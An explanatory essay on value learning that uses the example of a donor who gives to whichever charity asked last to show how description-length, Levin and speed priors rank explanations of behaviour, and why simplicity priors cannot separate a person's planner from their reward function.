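# How penalties on computation time affect the human values an AI infers from behaviour

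## What does it mean to infer a person's values from what they do?

Value learning is the attempt to build computer systems, called value learners, that work out what a person wants from evidence, mostly the person's behaviour, and then act on the answer. Any stretch of behaviour has many possible explanations, which attribute different wants to the person, so a value learner needs some way to rank explanations before it has seen much evidence. One old way is to prefer short explanations. Another is to prefer explanations that are both short and quick to compute, which amounts to a penalty on computation time. People often act on rules of thumb, which are quick to compute. A penalty on computation time could therefore make a value learner more likely to mistake purposeful behaviour for habit, and so to infer the wrong wants.

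The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the plan in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, named the broad challenge the value learning problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists inverse reinforcement learning as one possible solution.

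In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each situation is, and the system searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns high reward. Writing this function is easy for chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but much harder for cleaning a table. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

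Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had been doing something very similar under another name. Their survey also shows why someone would want the reward function even though copying the behaviour is easier. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour alone gives little idea of what drivers would do under a lower tax. Economists could calculate this by first estimating what drivers want. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

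### Planner and reward function

A person's policy specifies what they do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ represents what the person values in each situation. The planner $p$, which includes the person's biases and limits, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is a decomposition of the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

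Someone who loses a game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. Both could make the same moves, so a learner that sees only the moves must base its view of the player's skill on something else.

Most inverse reinforcement learning infers people's values by assuming that they act almost optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries a range of film genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best. A recommender built on this assumption will wrongly infer that she prefers the genres she was only trying out.

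The help a machine can offer also depends on the planner. As Christiano points out, a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate the person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, because that model determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to drop.

### A donor who gives to whichever charity asked last

A donor gives fifty dollars a month to whichever charity asked her last. She has done this for years and has never explained why. Her behaviour fits at least three different accounts of what she values and how she acts on those values.

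On the *rule reading*, she is following a habit. The planner contains the whole rule, and the reward function gives every outcome the same score. On the *request reading*, she wants the satisfaction of answering somebody who has asked, and her planner works well because she gets that each month. On the *poverty reading*, she wants to help the poor but rarely compares charities, so she gives to the one whose letter came last because it is on the table when she pays her bills. Her reward function then includes the welfare of people she will never meet, and her planner is bad at helping them.

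Suppose she hands her giving over to an automated assistant. If the rule reading is right, the assistant has nothing to promote, because her reward function ranks keeping up the payments and leaving the money in her account equally. If the request reading is right, the assistant should make sure requests reach her and let her answer them herself. Silently transferring the money to a better charity would take away what she is paying for. If the poverty reading is right, the assistant should make that transfer and can discard most of the letters. If it wrongly adopts the poverty reading, she may miss her letters and complain, but if it wrongly adopts the request reading, poor people lose out every month and she never notices.

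Some real donors resemble her. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. In some periods the ringers only rang, and in others they also looked shoppers in the eye and asked them to give. The spoken request raised giving by 45 to 69 percent. Yet when a speaking ringer stood at only one door, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used it went in or out another way. Adding a ringer at the second door raised giving so much that the economists attributed a large share of it to "passive givers", who neither seek out nor avoid a request.

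A learner that infers a reward function directly from these choices gets one answer for shoppers who meet the request and another for shoppers who see it coming. Andreoni and colleagues think that the request prompts empathy, and that people who know this about themselves avoid it to manage their giving and guilt. They acknowledge that a rival model, in which refusing a request brings unpleasant social pressure, can also explain their results. In that model, a donor gives partly to relieve discomfort, so a good assistant would keep the askers away from her, which is the opposite of what the request reading recommends.

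It remains unclear how common the dodging is. The Boston experiment had only sixteen blocks of time, and its designers had overlooked a third door that shoppers were using. Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment at a superstore in *Fair Weather Avoidance*. They found that 4.5 percent of people entering avoided the request, and that the effect disappeared in very cold weather.

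There is also some evidence for the poverty reading. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang* describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 US adults each chose one of ten hypothetical life-saving charities. Participants could first buy information on how much each charity achieved per dollar. About half the time the price came out of their own budget, and otherwise they could charge it to a partner's. The total spent was the same either way, but when the partner paid, the average gift did about 13 percent more good. At least when the money was imaginary, participants cared enough about impact to use the information but not always enough to pay for it themselves.

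We can't assume that about everyone. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found that donors give ineffectively partly because they don't know how to do better and partly because they aren't motivated to. Some facts about donors don't help us choose between the three readings, because all three predict them. For example, in a US survey reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *21% of Donors Use Charity Watchdog Services, Study Finds* (2020), 68 percent of donors rarely or never consulted the services that evaluate charities.

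### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A learner that follows Bayes' theorem starts by giving each explanation a weight, the prior. It then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the explanation were true, which is the likelihood. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that all the weights add up to one, gives the posterior. For an explanation $E$ and data $D$,

$$P(E \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(D)}.$$

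*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this formula to reward functions. A learner that only wants to compare two explanations can ignore $P(D)$, which is the same for both and cancels:

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E_1)}{P(D \mid E_2)} \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}.$$

We can count these ratios in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. An explanation with a one-bit head start begins with twice the weight of its rival. A ten-bit head start gives it 1,024 times the weight, and a twenty-bit head start gives it about a million times. We can count evidence in bits too. An observation that is twice as probable under the rival explanation is worth one bit in the rival's favour, so ten such observations cancel a ten-bit head start.

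The likelihood is where the planner comes back in. A reward function alone does not make any behaviour probable or improbable. As Armstrong and Mindermann write it, the probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and it has no value until somebody supplies $P(p)$, a prior over the ways people might plan.

The usual supply is a single planner, noisy rationality, which the literature also calls Boltzmann rationality. On this model a person can take any action, but better actions are exponentially more likely:

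$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the coefficient $\beta$ to model how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1.

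Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies the standard way of training language models on people's judgments of which answer is better. Pitis derives the exponential from the assumptions that the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ depend only on how much better $a$ is, and that better actions are always likelier. With three actions, the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $c$. So when differences in value add, the odds must multiply, and only an exponential does that. Pitis says the first assumption fails when options resemble one another. Suppose a donor likes an arts charity and a poverty charity equally and gives to each half the time. If a near-copy of the poverty charity is added, the formula predicts that two thirds of her gifts will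 go to poverty.

The donor who answers the last request poses a worse difficulty, because noisy rationality treats mistakes as random and hers all favour the later letter. Suppose a learner watches her make twenty gifts, each after two charities have written to her. She always gives to the one that wrote later, which is the charity that does more for the poor on ten of the twenty occasions. Suppose also that $\beta$ is set so that a noisily rational person picks the better of two options three times out of four. If she wants to help the poor, the probability of this record is $(3/4)^{10}(1/4)^{10}$. If she wants to answer requests, it is $(3/4)^{20}$. The second probability is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as large, which amounts to nearly sixteen bits of evidence that she wants to answer requests. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated mistakes mislead a learner that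 assumes noisy rationality.

Letting the planner vary removes the false confidence, but the gifts then no longer favour any reading. The poverty reading, paired with a planner that picks whichever charity asked last, predicts all twenty gifts with certainty. So does the rule reading, and so does the request reading with a planner that never makes mistakes. The likelihoods are now equal, so a reading that starts ten bits ahead in the prior stays ten bits ahead. Observing the donor in new situations can rule out particular pairs of reading and planner, for instance if she changes charity as soon as somebody hands her a free comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even her complete policy would not determine her reward function.

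### Shallow thinking, shallow values and the price of time

This donor could be called shallow in two senses. Her thinking is shallow if she does little planning or comparing before she acts, and her values are shallow if she cares only about the act of giving or the feeling it brings. On the poverty reading, only her thinking is shallow. The reverse also happens. A shopper who sees a bell ringer from the car park and walks seventy feet further to avoid being asked for money has planned ahead, possibly only for peace of mind. A learner may therefore be right that someone acts on a quick rule without having learned anything about how far that person's concern extends.

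Time enters the problem in two places, which are easy to confuse. The first is the donor's own thinking. Comparing charities takes her an evening and some effort, and this is part of the explanation of her behaviour. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews a family of such explanations, called resource rationality, in which people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. These explanations treat each step of thought as an action that takes time and effort, so a person keeps thinking only while the next step is worth it. Suppose the donor believes that an evening's research would make her fifty dollars do 13 percent more good. That is worth $6.50 in extra giving, so she may sensibly decide to read a novel instead, and we can't infer from that decision whether she cares.

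The time penalty applies to the learner's explanations of the donor's behaviour. Each explanation is a program that the learner could run to predict what the donor will do, and a prior with a time penalty gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Under some priors, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The learner's designer chooses the penalty to favour some programs over others. It doesn't represent fatigue, and it would apply in the same way to a program that predicts the weather.

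An explanation can describe a person who does very little thinking and still require a program that runs for a long time. For example, one explanation might be that the donor skips the comparison because it isn't worth the effort. To determine that, the program may have to make the comparison itself, in which case it runs for a long time and incurs a large penalty. A program that only looks up the latest letter predicts the same gift almost immediately.

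That second program is a heuristic model, in which a person applies quick rules with little or no look-ahead. The alternative is a reasoner model, in which the person works out which action serves their aims. The question is whether a time penalty makes a value learner favour heuristic models of people and, if so, whether the values it infers for the donor still include her concern for the poor.

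## How do description-length, Levin and speed priors score an explanation?

Each program $p$ that might explain the donor's behaviour has to print her record of gifts, coded as a string of 0s and 1s. The program is also a string of bits, and its length is $\ell(p)$. Its running time, $t(p)$, is the number of steps it takes to print the record. Priors on programs differ in how they combine length and running time into a starting weight.

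### Charging for length alone

Ray Solomonoff worked out the best-known prior of this kind in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$. A particular program of $\ell(p)$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

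$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers every program whose output starts with $x$. This is a description-length prior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. Running time doesn't appear in the formula, so a program that finishes in a second has no advantage over one of the same length that takes a century.

These programs are deterministic, but they can describe a person who acts partly at random. If an explanation treats twenty of the donor's choices as fair coin flips, a program that prints her actual record must contain twenty extra bits to specify the outcomes. Those bits divide the program's weight by $2^{20}$, just as the likelihood does in Bayes' theorem.

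*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the classical guarantee for this prior. If a program of $s$ bits generates the data, the total expected gap between the predicted and true probabilities is at most proportional to $s$, however long the sequence is.

Nobody can compute $M$, because however long a learner waits, a short program that is still running may yet print $x$, and no general method can determine whether it will. The first motive for penalising computation time was computability. Allender recalls in *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* that it drove early work on time-limited versions of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the same reason for his speed prior. Neither this reason nor the one he adds in *The New AI* (2003)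 is about how people think. His added reason is that if a machine with limited resources generated the data, then data that take very long to compute should be rare.

### Charging for each doubling of time

Leonid Levin developed a cost that includes time in the early 1970s, though he did not publish the definition until 1984:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \to x} \left\{ \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) \right\}.$$

Under Levin's measure, a 100-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 110, and doubling its running time raises the score to 111. The logarithm makes sense if we imagine searching for the program blindly. There are $2^{\ell}$ programs of length $\ell$, so running each of them for $t$ steps takes $2^{\ell} \times t$ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 t$. Levin's score therefore measures roughly how long it would take to find the program as well as run it.

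Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turned this cost into a prior, the Levin prior, by giving each program a weight of 2 to the minus its cost:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}.$$

### The FAST algorithm and the original speed prior

Schmidhuber introduced his own, older speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It starts from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs side by side in phases. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of length $\ell(p) \le i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. The next phase restarts these programs with twice as many steps each and adds programs that are one bit longer.

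For example, a 3-bit program that needs 8 steps to print $x$ is too long for FAST to run in phases 1 and 2. It gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4, four in phase 5 and eight in phase 6, where it first finishes. Its Levin cost is also 6, since $3 + \log_2 8 = 6$. In general, a program first finishes in the phase whose number is its Levin cost, rounded up, and it finishes again in every later phase.

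The speed prior gives phase $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$ and gives each program that finishes in that phase a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$:

$$S_{Fast}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $p \to_i x$ means that the program prints $x$ in phase $i$. The 3-bit program collects $\frac{1}{8} \times (\frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{128} + \dots)$. The series in brackets adds up to $\frac{1}{32}$, so the total is $\frac{1}{256}$. For any program, the phase weights from its first success onwards add up to twice the weight of the first one, or about $2 \times 2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p)$. Multiplying by the program's own weight, $2^{-\ell(p)}$, brings in the length a second time. Rounding the phase number changes the result by less than a factor of two, so Filan and colleagues conclude that, up to a constant factor,

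$$S_{Fast}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p)}.$$

Schmidhuber also describes a randomised procedure, GUESS, that has the same effect. The machine first tosses a coin to set a time budget, with each doubling of the budget half as likely as the last. Whenever the program needs another bit, the machine tosses the coin to choose it and halves the remaining time. Longer programs are therefore less likely to come up and have less time to finish.

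### Exchange rates between length and time

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, removed the logarithm from Levin's cost and charged for the number of steps itself:

$$KT(x) = \min_{d} \left\{ \ell(d) + t \right\}.$$

Here $d$ is a description from which the machine can compute any single symbol of $x$ within $t$ steps. Because it computes one symbol at a time, $t$ can be much smaller than the length of $x$. Allender and colleagues designed this linear-time cost to study circuits, not as a prior, but we can turn it into weights in the same way as Levin's cost.

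The last column of the table compares two programs that print the same record. One is 100 bits long and takes 10,240 steps, while the other is 108 bits long and takes 10 steps.

| Prior or cost | Weight of a program | Extra time that costs as much as one extra bit | Odds between the two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior, $M$ | $2^{-\ell}$ | No amount, because time is free | 256 to 1 for the slow program |
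| Levin prior, $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-\ell}/t$ | Running twice as long | 4 to 1 for the fast program |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, $S_{Fast}$ | $2^{-2\ell}/t$ | Running four times as long | 64 to 1 for the slow program |
| Linear-time cost, $KT$ | $2^{-(\ell+t)}$ | Running one step longer | $2^{10{,}222}$ to 1 for the fast program |

Schmidhuber's original speed prior, $S_{Fast}$, penalises length more heavily, relative to time, than the Levin prior, $S_{Kt}$. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight under both, but an extra bit of length halves the weight under $S_{Kt}$ and quarters it under $S_{Fast}$. $S_{Fast}$ therefore ranks programs by $\ell + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 t$, giving log running time half the weight it has under $S_{Kt}$. A designer who wanted to penalise slow explanations, and chose the speed prior because of its name, would often get a ranking closer to the Solomonoff prior's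 than $S_{Kt}$ would give.

The time penalty can also be varied by dividing $2^{-\ell}$ by $t^{\alpha}$. This gives the Solomonoff prior at $\alpha = 0$ and the Levin prior at $\alpha = 1$, and at $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$ it ranks programs in the same order as Schmidhuber's speed prior. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer a particular $\alpha$ for a learner that studies people.

The practical meaning of one bit depends on the programming language. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a test that calculates both Solomonoff and Levin weights for programs in a tiny language with five instructions and a halt symbol. With six symbols, each instruction takes about 2.6 bits. Under the Levin weighting, adding an instruction therefore lowers a program's weight about as much as running six times as long.

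### What the time penalty does to learning

Schmidhuber wanted the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps to have a total weight inversely proportional to $t$. Filan and colleagues prove that under $S_{Kt}$ this total is at most $1/t$, so all the strings that take more than a million steps to print have a total weight of at most one millionth. Every program $p$ for a string that takes more than $t$ steps to print contributes less than $2^{-\ell(p)}/t$. The terms $2^{-\ell(p)}$ are probabilities of mutually exclusive coin-flip sequences, so they add up to at most 1.

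The penalty can also grow as the record gets longer. Suppose two programs both print the donor's record correctly for ever, and that for the first $n$ symbols the fast one takes $n$ steps and the slow one $n^2$. The slow program is then $n$ times slower, while any advantage it has in length stays fixed. If it is 20 bits shorter, it loses its lead under $S_{Kt}$ after about a million symbols and under $S_{Fast}$ after about a trillion. Schmidhuber proved for his prior, and Filan and colleagues proved for theirs, that in general programs whose running time grows faster contribute a vanishing share of the weight. But if the slow program is always 1,000 times slower, its time penalty under $S_{Kt}$ stays at about 10 bits and it keeps its lead.

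A learner with a time penalty still has to predict well. Suppose that some process generates $n$ symbols, and that a polynomial-time calculation can estimate their probabilities to within a constant factor. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.) Let $L_n$ be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the process. Filan and colleagues show that a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ loses at most

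$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}$$

more than that, where $D_n$ grows no faster than $\log n$. For a deterministic process, if correct predictions cost nothing, $L_n$ is zero and the number of errors grows only logarithmically. The logarithm comes from the time penalty, because a program that takes $n^k$ steps pays $k \log_2 n$ bits for them. The Solomonoff predictor's bound is better only by a logarithmic factor.

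Filan and colleagues could prove such a bound for $S_{Fast}$ only when the sequence is deterministic and some program prints it in polynomial time. Randomness is a problem because $S_{Fast}$ counts length twice. If an explanation leaves twenty of the donor's choices to a fair coin, they add 20 bits to its penalty under $S_{Kt}$ and 40 under $S_{Fast}$. Over a long record, the extra penalty can grow in proportion to the number of choices, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable result holds for $S_{Fast}$ on random sequences. This matters for value learning because noisy rationality, the usual planner, treats people as partly random. Even the guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ fails if the correct model of a person takes more than polynomial time to run, as a model that searches through every possible plan might.

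Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study data that alternate between inputs and a fixed function's responses, much as the donor's record alternates between letters and gifts. The function resembles a person's policy, so errors in predicting the responses matter most. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if the Solomonoff predictor's errors on the responses are each raised to a power above 1, their sum is finite. Their bound for general patterns is exponential in the length of the program that describes the pattern. But if the function runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound is only polynomial in the length of its program. So assuming that people's responses are quick to compute improves the bound even for a learner whose prior ignores time.

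The choice of prior also affects whether a learner expects to find a better explanation later. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study how likely it is that more computation will reveal a shorter program for the same data, and prove that this chance falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement. The speed prior is the most conservative of the priors they compare, and a learner using it treats the best compression found so far as final. If that learner already had a quick rule for the donor, it would have little reason to keep looking for a shorter but slower explanation.

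### How hard the priors are to compute

Penalising computation time makes both priors computable, but approximating them is slow. Filan and colleagues give a method that approximates $S_{Fast}$ to any chosen accuracy in time exponential in the length of the string. Their method for $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. The double penalty on program length makes $S_{Fast}$ easier to approximate. If a learner runs FAST for 20 phases and stops, the contributions it has missed add up to at most a millionth under $S_{Fast}$. Under $S_{Kt}$, quick programs of more than 20 bits could still contribute nearly 5 percent in total, so the learner may need exponentially more phases to reach the same accuracy.

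Neither $S_{Kt}$ nor $S_{Fast}$ is computable in polynomial time. To prove this for $S_{Kt}$, Filan and colleagues assume it is computable in polynomial time and build a sequence in which each next symbol is the one $S_{Kt}$ makes less likely. A polynomial-time program could then print this sequence, so the $S_{Kt}$ predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on it. But the predictor gets every symbol wrong by construction, which is a contradiction. However, if some program prints a sequence in polynomial time, a learner can approximate $S_{Fast}$ along that sequence in polynomial time and $S_{Kt}$ in exponential time.

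As of October 2026, nobody had proved that Levin's cost $Kt$ cannot be computed in polynomial time, and Goldberg and colleagues list this as a long-standing open problem. They also describe a result that if time-limited Kolmogorov complexity could be estimated efficiently, a general form of sequence prediction could be done efficiently too. Standard conjectures in cryptography imply that no such predictor exists. Any practical value learner will therefore use a rough substitute for these priors, such as a restricted family of models with a penalty on computation.

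### The choice of machine

All these formulas assume a particular universal machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The standard reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other once it has a translation program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that when a learner predicts with one machine instead of another, its extra loss in bits is less than the length of the shortest translation program. Because that limit is fixed, the extra loss becomes negligible over a long sequence.

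The reply works for prediction, but it is much less reassuring when explanations predict the same behaviour, because more data then never removes an advantage that the choice of machine gave one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a further danger for learners that act on their beliefs, the "dogmatic prior". An agent with this prior believes strongly that it will receive zero reward for ever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it may never converge to acting optimally.

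Penalising computation time gives the choice of machine another way to affect the ranking. If one machine takes ten times as long as another on every program, the slower machine adds the same 3.3 bits to every program's penalty under $S_{Kt}$, so the ranking doesn't change. Under $KT$, each step adds a bit, so a gap of 1,000 steps between two programs becomes a gap of 10,000, which can change the ranking.

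Real slowdowns are rarely so uniform. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) allows for a universal machine that slows programs down by a factor of about $\log t$, and treats this as inessential. That factor is about 3 for a ten-step program and about 20 for a million-step program, so it shifts the odds between them by a factor of six under $S_{Kt}$. The shift doesn't matter in a theorem about very long strings, but it could decide which of two closely scored explanations of the donor ranks higher. Schmidhuber recommends machines with several work tapes because using a single tape can square the running time, which would raise the time penalty for the million-step program from 20 bits to 40.

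### Average time, worst-case time and circuits

A program that explains a person's behaviour may run quickly in some situations and slowly in others. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) distinguishes priors that penalise the average number of steps from those that penalise the maximum. Suppose that, on one explanation, the donor answers the latest letter in 99 months out of 100 and compares every charity in the remaining month. The program takes 10 steps in each of the 99 months and a million steps in the other, so the maximum is a million and the average is about 10,000. If the penalty is logarithmic, it is 6.6 bits larger under the maximum than under the average. $S_{Kt}$ penalises the total time the program takes to print the whole record, so it ranks programs in the same way as a prior that penalises the average over that record.

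Hubinger also counts penalties on circuits as speed priors. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, called gates, with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes if gates can operate at the same time. For example, picking the best of 1,024 charities by a knockout tournament takes 1,023 comparisons but only ten rounds. A penalty on size grows with the number of comparisons, whereas a penalty on depth grows only with the number of rounds. Under a depth penalty, an explanation in which the donor considers a great many charities at once is therefore penalised only slightly more than one in which she considers a few.

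Turing-machine time cannot serve as a prior on its own, because infinitely many machines can run equally fast, and they cannot all have the same positive weight if the weights are to add up to 1. The prior must also penalise description length, and the designer must choose how to weigh length against time. Hubinger points out that a prior on circuit size needs no separate length penalty, because the number of gates is already a kind of description length. He also warns that a strong enough penalty on circuit depth or Turing-machine time favours a lookup table, which stores an answer for every situation in the data and is no use in a new one.

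Circuit size is closely related to $KT$. A program can repeat one instruction a million times with a short loop, but a circuit needs new gates for every repetition, so its size grows with computation time. Allender and colleagues prove that each measure is at most a polynomial function of the other. That is a tight connection for complexity theory, but it doesn't guarantee that priors based on the two measures will agree, because each extra unit of a measure halves an explanation's weight. The explicit bounds in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) allow circuit size to grow as fast as the fourth power of $KT$. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) suggests that the two measures may not capture the same idea.

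## Can any of these priors single out a person's values?

Suppose a learner already has the donor's complete policy, so it can predict what she would do with any pile of letters in any month and would gain nothing from watching her for another year. Armstrong and Mindermann start from this generous assumption and ask whether the learner can split her policy into the right planner and the right reward function. They prove that a description-length prior cannot rule out several absurd splits, because these are almost as short as the shortest possible split. They also argue, less conclusively, that the split most people would find sensible is considerably longer. An appendix extends the proof to measures that penalise running time.

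### Any reward function fits any policy

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$, namely the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So every gift the donor makes is consistent with a reward function that favours children going hungry, if her planner answers the latest letter regardless of what she wants. Conversely, any planner that can produce her policy will do so for some reward function.

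Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. A learner can't infer the scale of the donor's rewards from her behaviour, but this is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change her preferences. Two reward functions may make the same actions optimal in one environment and different actions optimal in another, but a learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the complete policy already covers every situation.

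An assistant that acts on a guess about $R$ therefore takes a risk. Its regret is the gap between the best score that any policy could get under the donor's real reward function and the score that its own policy gets:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. They proved that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to assistants, because an irrational person's behaviour is a corrupted guide to what the person wants.

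We can see why by comparing a reward function with its negative. Suppose that under $R$ the assistant's options are worth between −100 and +100, and that no reward function allows a wider range. An option worth +20 falls 80 short of the best. Under $-R$ the same option is worth −20 and the best is still +100, so it falls 120 short. The two shortfalls add up to 200 for any option, the worst possible regret, so at least one is 100 or more. The safest choice is an option worth 0, which falls 100 short either way.

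A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret theorem, and rightly recommended giving more space to the results on simplicity. The regret theorem concerns the worst case and assumes nothing about which reward functions are likely. If a learner's prior includes well-founded assumptions about people, such as that hardly anyone wants children to go hungry, the worst case may matter little. Researchers usually get around "no free lunch" theorems of this kind by adding a preference for simple explanations.

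### Three decompositions made out of the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that produces both. They then construct three pairs that need only very short programs, given the policy, but are useless to an assistant.

The indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, produces the donor's policy whatever reward function it receives. Pairing it with a reward function that is zero everywhere gives $(p_\pi, 0)$, which extends the rule reading to the donor's whole life. On this reading, she answers the latest letter, goes to work and phones her sister, but none of it matters to her, so an assistant would again have nothing to promote.

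The greedy planner, $p_g$, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to everything else. Under $(p_g, R_\pi)$, the donor wants to do exactly what she does. For her gifts alone, this resembles the request reading, but over her complete policy it is much cruder. If she means to write a cheque for \$50 but writes \$500, the mistake is a slip under the request reading, but it gets a reward of 1 under $R_\pi$, so an assistant would never correct it.

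The last pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, reverses both the planner and the reward function. For any planner $p$, the planner $-p$ flips the sign of the reward function and then does what $p$ would do, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under $-R_\pi$, answering the latest letter scores −1 and everything else scores 0. This pair therefore implies that the donor hates answering the latest letter but does it every month because it has the lowest reward. An assistant that inferred this pair would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

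These pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair that produces her policy. Running that pair's planner on its reward function yields the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these conversions add at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest pair.

The argument works only if $c$ is small, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to think it is. In most programming languages, for example, the greedy planner is a short loop that compares rewards and remembers the best action so far. But they don't calculate $c$. If $c$ is 3 bits, the shortest pair has at most eight times the weight of a degenerate one. If $c$ is 30 bits, it could have about a billion times the weight, and the learner could safely ignore the degenerate pairs whenever the sensible pair was 30 bits shorter. A reviewer of their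 paper made a similar complaint about a constant in the draft and asked for an upper bound. Armstrong and Mindermann also exclude contrived languages in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. They call these languages unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

Some obvious repairs fail. Penalising only the planner's length favours $(p_g, R_\pi)$, whose planner is as simple as a planner can be, and penalising only the reward function's length favours $(p_\pi, 0)$. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But a learner could still meet that requirement by assuming that the donor follows a rule without caring in odd months and wants to do exactly what she does in even months.

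### The donor who tries to harm the poor

The sign flip also works on sensible pairs. Negating both parts of the poverty reading gives a donor who wants the poor to be worse off but whose planner gets everything backwards, so she sends them money. The flips take only a few instructions. If they add 4 bits to the program, the poverty reading has 16 times the weight of its opposite, and that ratio holds for as long as the learner runs because both readings predict the same behaviour. That leaves a probability of about 6 percent that a helpful assistant should be making the poor poorer. The poverty reading might even be the longer program, since a planner written to minimise losses would need an extra negation to maximise benefits.

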